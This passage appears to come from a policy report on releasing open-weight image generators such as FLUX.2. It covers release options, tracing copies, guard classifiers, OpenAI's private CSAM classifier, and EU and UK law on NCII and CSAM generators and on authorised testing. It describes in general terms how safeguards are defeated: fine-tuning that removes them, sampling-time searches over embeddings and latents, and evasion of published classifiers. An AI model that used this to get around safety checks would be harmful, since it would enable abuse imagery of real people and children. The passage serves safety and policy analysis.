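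One technical scheme, split deployment, would give users only part of the model to run on their own devices and keep the rest on the developer's server. This is awkward for diffusion models because the two parts have to communicate at every denoising step, so a picture that takes 30 steps needs 30 exchanges. If the hidden part is small, an attacker can also easily reconstruct it. Casper and colleagues discuss two other schemes, locking a model to particular hardware and running it in encrypted form, but expect both to suit only niche uses. Current encryption frameworks can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas even the smallest FLUX.2 has 4 billion.

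A gated download, where people must meet some condition such as accepting the licence before they get the files, is much simpler. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry lists FLUX.2 [dev] as gated on the hosting site Hugging Face. A gate may discourage casual misuse and give the developer a record of who downloaded the model directly. But once someone passes a copy on, the gate no longer controls who has the model, so a gated release is as irreversible as an open one.

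Withholding a model altogether makes sense when testing reveals a serious failure that the developer can neither repair nor contain in a hosted service. It is also the only choice that leaves all the other options open.

### What a release adds, for good and ill

Black Forest Labs had Cinder test rival models partly to estimate marginal risk, the risk its own release would add. If the company kept FLUX.2 private, people could still use the less resistant generators they already have, but designers, researchers and small companies would go without a better tool.

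This argument works well for misuse by prompting alone. If FLUX.2 is ten times as resistant as the alternatives, someone determined to misuse a model has no reason to choose the unmodified FLUX.2, so its release adds little risk through prompting. But its safeguards will not protect anyone from that person, who will use a rival model.

The added risk is more likely to come from modified copies. A fine-tuned FLUX.2 might produce more realistic pictures than a fine-tuned older generator, produce them faster, or be better at editing photographs of real people. To estimate marginal risk, a developer should compare the new model after fine-tuning with the best modified model that misusers already have, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Black Forest Labs' tenfold figure compares models as their developers released them, so it does not show how much risk modified copies would add.

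Bengio and colleagues warn that risk can build up gradually. To guard against this, a developer can also set an absolute limit on the failure rate, so that the limit does not rise when a rival releases a model that fails more often. Casper and colleagues think it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. They think some models could enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed could hinder science or concentrate power.

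Openness has some safety benefits. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Similarly, outsiders could test concept erasure on Stable Diffusion with learned embeddings and inverted latents because its weights were public. They could not have run the same white-box tests on a closed generator. Black Forest Labs (2025) also argues that its open models invite scrutiny, encourage experiments and lower costs. The company counts over 400 million downloads of open models developed by its founding team, which shows demand but doesn't measure the models' benefits.

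Full scrutiny requires more than published weights. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev], so outsiders can test how the model behaves but have little way to check what the filters removed. Casper and colleagues add that some major open-weight developers impose legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing. A developer that cites scrutiny as a reason for release should permit such testing in its licence and publish its own methods and results.

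### Tracing copies after release

After a release, the developer may need to know whether a model offered online is a modified copy of its own. Black Forest Labs, for example, could use this when it sends a takedown request. Casper and colleagues review two main ways to check.

The developer can put a watermark in the weights, such as an unusual behaviour or a faint pattern in their values, and look for it later. This is more durable than a watermark added by the sampling software, which users can switch off. But evaluations have found that common modifications, such as fine-tuning, merging two models, and storing the weights at lower precision, can make current watermarks undetectable. People make these changes for ordinary reasons, so a watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

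The other way is to compare the weights of two models statistically to determine whether one descends from the other. A single comparison takes little computation, but mapping all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also have trouble with merged models and with models trained to imitate another model's outputs. Tracing is therefore more useful for investigating one suspicious model than for monitoring every model derived from a release, and it cannot find a copy that stays on a private computer.

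Old versions stay in use too. Black Forest Labs now lists FLUX 3 as its current generation, but existing copies of FLUX.2 will not gain any safeguards the company adds to FLUX 3.

### The classifier as a second decision

A developer can decide separately whether to publish its generator and each of its classifiers. Publishing the generator lets people make pictures without supervision, while publishing a classifier lets them practise evading a check that a host or platform may rely on.

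A hospital or a small company can run an open guard model on its own computers without sending private text to anyone. Researchers can also test it thoroughly. Lee and colleagues could expose the weakness of Llama Guard 4 because Meta had published the weights. If Meta had kept them private, the same weakness might have existed without anyone outside the company measuring it.

OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open-weight guard that reads a policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. A host can change the rules by rewriting the policy instead of training a new classifier. OpenAI cautions that the guard can be slow and need a lot of computation, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. The 20-billion-parameter version matched or slightly beat the 120-billion version on the two public benchmarks in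 the report, so a host should test the smaller one before paying to run the larger one.

The disadvantage of publishing a classifier is that anyone can search for its failures on their own computer, which matters most for a platform that checks uploads with an unmodified copy. A sensible arrangement is to publish one classifier with the generator, for the many deployers who want to prevent accidental harm, and for hosts and platforms to add a private one trained on different data, so that fewer evasions transfer to it.

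### OpenAI's restricted CSAM classifier

OpenAI made a different choice for CSAM. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, dated 16 November 2026, announced a classifier for images not yet identified and added to a list of known material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that vetted organisations can use it for free through an API, which lets their software send images to OpenAI and receive the results. The classifier also separately signals whether an image may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it.

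To get access, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) attributes this requirement to the sensitivity of the material and notes that other free tools for detecting new CSAM have it too. (ROOST makes free safety software and has connected the classifier to its own review tool.) Offering only an API also keeps the parameters, and so the gradients, out of public hands, though nothing in ROOST's explanation suggests that this was a motive.

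Thorn, a child-safety organisation, sells detection tools. Its *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* page advertises a self-hosted option that limits how much data a customer has to share. This can reduce privacy concerns, but if the classifier itself ran on the customer's computers, the customer would have to protect it from theft.

OpenAI kept the classifier private but released a model card (OpenAI, 2026), a document that describes how a model works, how its developer tested it and where it falls short. According to ROOST, this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. It covers photographs and AI-generated images and reports results by age, race and sex. According to the card, the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

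The results by race show why a model card is worth having. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, Black children get much less protection. The cause is unclear, and since no other provider has published comparable figures, nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for disclosing the gap and expect it to investigate and improve. One of them, Camille François, works with ROOST, which may incline them towards praise, though they also highlight this unfavourable result.

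The card also explains why a classifier's alarms can be much less reliable in use than in a test. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. In a test set where half the images show abuse, more than 99% of its alarms are correct. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 shows abuse, a million uploads contain 100 such images. The classifier catches 85 of them and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. A platform that planned its human review from the test result would have far too few reviewers.

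OpenAI's figures from real use are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself. It estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, and that SafetyKit, another early partner, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. The 72% is the share of flags that were correct and the 90% is the share of cases the classifier caught, so they are not comparable. None of these figures measures how well the classifier would hold up against someone searching for images it doesn't flag.

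A developer of an open-weight generator cannot bundle this classifier with the download, so it does not replace a published filter. It suits the hosts and platforms that receive the pictures. They still depend on OpenAI for most of what they know about its accuracy, so the shared, independent benchmarks called for in the model card matter. ROOST has begun a research project on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. Approved testers could measure a private classifier in this way without its developer releasing the weights.

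### A checklist for the decision

The left column of this table lists the evidence a developer should record before a release. The right column gives an example from Black Forest Labs' February 2026 account of FLUX.2.

| Evidence to record | The account of FLUX.2 |
|---|---|
| Threat model: the harm, and the misuser's access, skill, time and computing budget | Names NCII and CSAM as the main harms, with no limit on time or computation |
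| Training data: what the filter removed, how much it missed, and a comparison with unfiltered training | Names the filtered categories, without amounts or error rates |
| Failure rates: absolute figures for each harm, with the number of images per prompt | Relative rates, from nearly 4,000 prompts |
| Unfamiliar attacks: results on tests that the developer did not see during training | None reported |
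| Searches over inputs: prompts, embeddings, noise and latents, with the effort spent on each | Varied prompts and input pictures only |
| Fine-tuning: how much data, time and money it takes to undo the safeguards, measured on a harmless stand-in | Not measured |
| Labelling: human checks, including pictures that a detector passed | Human labelers classified the outputs |
| Ordinary use: what the safeguards cost in quality, especially for lawful subjects close to the prohibited ones | General quality ratings |
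| Marginal risk: a comparison with the best modified models that misusers already have | Comparison with rival models as released |
| Access: the stages before full release, and the result that would have stopped it | Tests at several stages of training, with no stopping rule |
| Classifier: misses and false alarms for each group of people, results under adaptive evaluation, and who may have the weights and why | Filters supplied with the weights, without error rates |
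| After release: how the developer will trace copies, receive reports and respond | Monitoring, takedown requests and a contact address for safety reports |

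## What the law forbids and what testers may do

A developer's safety evidence can also affect whether a release is lawful. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that can readily produce NCII or CSAM and lack adequate safeguards. The United Kingdom has made it a crime to supply some image generators. Criminal law also restricts testing, because generating CSAM to find out whether a model can do so may be an offence.

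### The EU ban

The ban comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers CSAM, as defined in an existing EU directive. The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures of adults or nudes that show no identifiable person, and it probably does not cover text alone.

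The ban binds providers and deployers differently. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. Providers break the law in either of two cases:

- They intend the system to produce such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

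The second case is the relevant one for a general-purpose generator. In that case, a generator that can draw nudity is illegal only if its provider has also failed to add adequate safeguards.

A deployer, who uses a system professionally, breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making such material. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that individuals have no deployer obligations when their use is purely personal. The weekend misuser in the earlier threat model, who makes a fake intimate picture of a colleague at home, is therefore probably outside the AI Act, though national criminal law may still apply.

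The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €700,000, and a company with a turnover of €2 billion up to €140 million.

The ban had little visible effect on its first day. Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis checked the ten most popular "nudifier" sites, which remove the clothes from people in photographs. Nine were still accessible from at least two EU countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). When the researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman, eight of the ten removed clothing. These services exist to do what the law forbids, so the audit is a test of enforcement and provides little evidence of how regulators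 will treat a general-purpose open-weight model.

### Open weights under the EU ban

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 5.

It is less clear whether publishing weights alone counts as placing an AI system on the market. The AI Act's original preamble treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer who publishes only weights could therefore argue that the ban does not apply yet. That argument would be weaker if the release included sampling code and a demonstration app. The preamble to the new ban mentions "open-source releases", so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them.

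A developer also needs to know what counts as a "significant technical modification". Neither Article 5 nor the preamble defines the phrase, but the ways around a safeguard differ in how well they fit it:

- Ordinary prompts and new random seeds modify nothing, so failures on them clearly count.
- Sampling-time optimization leaves the weights unchanged. If a user can run the search with ready-made software, a provider would struggle to call it a significant modification of the generator. The provider has a better argument if the user must write new code.
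- Leaving out an external filter changes the system, but the change may be tiny.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so it fits the phrase best. However, light fine-tuning can be quick and cheap, and a regulator might not consider it significant.

If this reading is right, a developer who relies only on the filter supplied with the weights takes a legal risk. The ban would also give developers more reason to test against inputs found by search than against fine-tuning, although fine-tuned models are the greater practical danger for CSAM.

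"Reproducible" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a picture can be recreated exactly. With many samplers, anyone who has the prompt, seed and settings can do that, even if only one seed in a million produces the picture, so a single failure would be enough. The more natural reading is that users can get such pictures fairly dependably, in which case the failure rate would matter.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

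The preamble's numbered recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create obligations themselves. Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, controlling prompts and outputs, classifying and filtering content, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. A safeguard should be reasonable for the particular system. It is adequate if it matches the state of the art and can "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. The provider also has to allow for foreseeable circumvention that takes no significant technical modification.

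The recital is more lenient than Article 5, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the outcome. If a safeguard cut failures from 40% of hostile prompts to 2%, the provider could claim to have sufficiently reduced the likelihood, but someone who tried 100 such prompts would still probably succeed. Neither text specifies an acceptable failure rate, a number of attempts or a required test. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs measurements, but relative figures like those published for FLUX.2 would not show a regulator how often the model fails.

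Data cleaning and refusal training, or their image equivalents, are the only listed safeguards that come with the weights. The recital makes some allowance for this, since corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system. It suggests that providers who keep control of the system, for instance by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse. The developer of an open model might instead publish a corrected version, warn companies that use the old one and ask hosting sites to remove harmful copies.

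The European Commission has drafted guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version will probably not settle every dispute. In *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, which covers the Act's earlier prohibitions, the Commission said that its guidelines are non-binding and that the authoritative interpretation comes from the EU's Court of Justice. A developer releasing a model in the meantime should keep a dated record of which safeguards were available at the time and why it chose the ones it did.

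### The UK offences

The UK's new offences are in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to law firm DWF's briefing for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

One offence in force since then covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a "thing" for generating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. That last term describes downloadable weights more plainly than the EU's "AI system" does. The court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant had made or supplied the thing for that use. Someone who fine-tunes a model on nude photographs and advertises it with before-and-after pictures would presumably meet that test, but a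 company that releases a general-purpose generator presumably would not, at least if the model's abilities were the only evidence.

Defendants can escape conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. This may be more demanding than the EU standard. A developer with several good safeguards could still lose the defence by omitting another that was cheap and effective. The defendant bears the burden of proof, so a developer without test records would struggle to establish the defence.

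Sections 72 to 74 of the Act create separate offences for CSAM generators. They make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a thing "made or adapted for use for" creating CSAM images, or for making their creation easier. The maximum sentence is five years. There is no "all reasonable steps" defence, but people charged with possession or supply have a defence if they prove they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was. In August 2026, the official legislation website still marked these sections as not in force, so developers should check their current status.

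In its May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government promises that the CSAM offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse, for example by training them on abuse images. The factsheet is not law, but the promise fits the wording of the offence, since a developer does not make a general-purpose generator for creating CSAM. But the wording may cover more than modified weights. A learned embedding is also information in electronic form, so one made to generate CSAM with an unmodified model might count.

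Under the Act, a site that merely stores files does not commit either offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and, on finding out, promptly removes the file or disables access to it. A site that hosts models therefore needs people who can act on reports. Managers who consent to or connive at an offence by their company are personally liable.

For text models, the law firm Wiggin points to a further offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and to a new power to regulate harms from chatbots.

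### The position in the United States

US federal law addresses the problem mainly by regulating images. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, of identifiable people without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies to people who publish images and to platforms, so releasing a generator does not by itself breach it.

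The federal definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of real children. As the statute stood in 2025, one defence to possession covered people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. This defence suits accidental discovery but not a planned test. States have their own laws on both kinds of image, and a developer has to check the laws wherever it tests and releases the model.

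### Who has to do what

The following table compares the EU ban with the UK offences on image generators, including the CSAM offences not yet in force in August 2026.

| Person or company | EU AI Act | UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releasing a generator | Must not offer a system meant for NCII or CSAM, or one that foreseeably produces them without adequate safeguards | Must not make or supply a generator for fake intimate images (unless it took all reasonable steps) or for CSAM |
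| Company running the model as a service | Has the same duties if it offers the system under its own name | Can commit the same offences, since a service counts as a "thing" |
| Site storing model files | No separate rule in the new points | Commits no offence if it did not know and acts promptly on finding out |
| Professional user | Must not use a system for the purpose of making NCII or CSAM | Must not adapt a model for either use, or possess one made for CSAM |
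| Private user | Outside the Act if the use is purely personal | Same rules as for a professional user |

### Objections to the standards

One objection is that developers cannot tell in advance what the law requires, because "reasonable", "adequate" and "significant" are matters of degree. This is a particular problem for open releases, which developers cannot correct afterwards. The usual defence is that a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date, which is persuasive because earlier erasure methods do not carry over directly to newer generators. But regulators could keep the flexible standard and still publish example tests that specify the number of attempts and the kinds of search they expect.

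The rules also burden open release more than hosting, because open developers have fewer safeguards available. Testers have easily undone existing safeguards, so if a court required weights to withstand determined fine-tuning, probably no capable open generator could comply. The exception for significant technical modification appears to prevent that result. The Parliament and Council also describe the ban as closely tailored and expressly leave providers free to develop a system's technical capabilities.

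That exception leads to the opposite criticism, that the ban is too weak. A developer could release a model knowing that others will fine-tune it for abuse, and be responsible only for what the unmodified version does. Whoever modifies the model would be responsible for the rest, and may be anonymous. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the vote on the law as 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, but the same vote postponed several unrelated obligations, so I can't infer much political opposition from it.

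### What testers may do

Before the UK changed its law, the government acknowledged in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that criminal liability prevented developers from testing models for CSAM. The Act empowers ministers to authorise testers, who could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and NCII, and that the government widened the plan to include other child abuse material, such as advice on grooming, which makes it relevant to text models. Protection is not automatic, so a developer needs to confirm that the necessary regulations are in force and that its own authorisation covers the planned test.

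The EU ban on CSAM systems has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that someone had a lawful reason for an otherwise criminal act. Recital 13 gives the example of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) to check compliance with the ban. Because the exception depends on national law, a test that is lawful in one member state may be a crime in another. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, describes the defence as limited and refers to "authorised testing". The EU is also revising the directive that defines these crimes, and the provisional agreement of June 2026 still needed formal adoption.

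Point (ba), on intimate images of adults, has no equivalent exception for testing. But the ban does not cover images made with the consent of the person shown, so testers could use photographs of adults who have explicitly agreed to that use. They could also use images of an invented person, as Shultz and Mantzarlis did. Such a test shows whether a service will undress the person in a picture, but not whether it would recognise and protect a real person.

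Most researchers testing safeguards against CSAM have to use a harmless stand-in, as in the "child wearing glasses" study. Such a test can show that a kind of safeguard fails, but a safeguard that passes may still fail on the prohibited concept. EAP, for example, succeeded with ordinary objects but not with nudity. Adult nudity is a closer substitute for some purposes, but testing with it cannot show how a model combines sexual content with childhood.

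An authorised tester can measure the prohibited concept directly, but other researchers cannot inspect the images or freely repeat the test. UK authorisation would not protect a tester who uses a server in a country that forbids the same work.

Sampling-time optimization makes these limits more serious. A search for failures may generate thousands of pictures, and if its target is CSAM, every success may be a crime. Only authorised testers should run such a search. Even a search for lawful content can produce an illegal picture by accident, so before starting, any team needs legal advice on how to stop the search and how to secure and report the material.

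Authorised testers could help everyone else by running the same searches on one model for both a stand-in and the prohibited concept. If the stand-in reappeared in 1% of images and the prohibited concept in 5%, other developers would know that their stand-in results were too optimistic. They could not simply multiply their own rates by five, because the ratio might differ on another model.

Testers must also be careful about what they write down. Another part of the Act, not yet in force in August 2026, extends an existing offence of possessing guidance on child sexual abuse to cover guidance on creating such images. The new Scottish version has a defence for people with a legitimate reason. A tester's report can give the failure rates, the kinds of input and the computation used without including the prompts or files that caused the failures.
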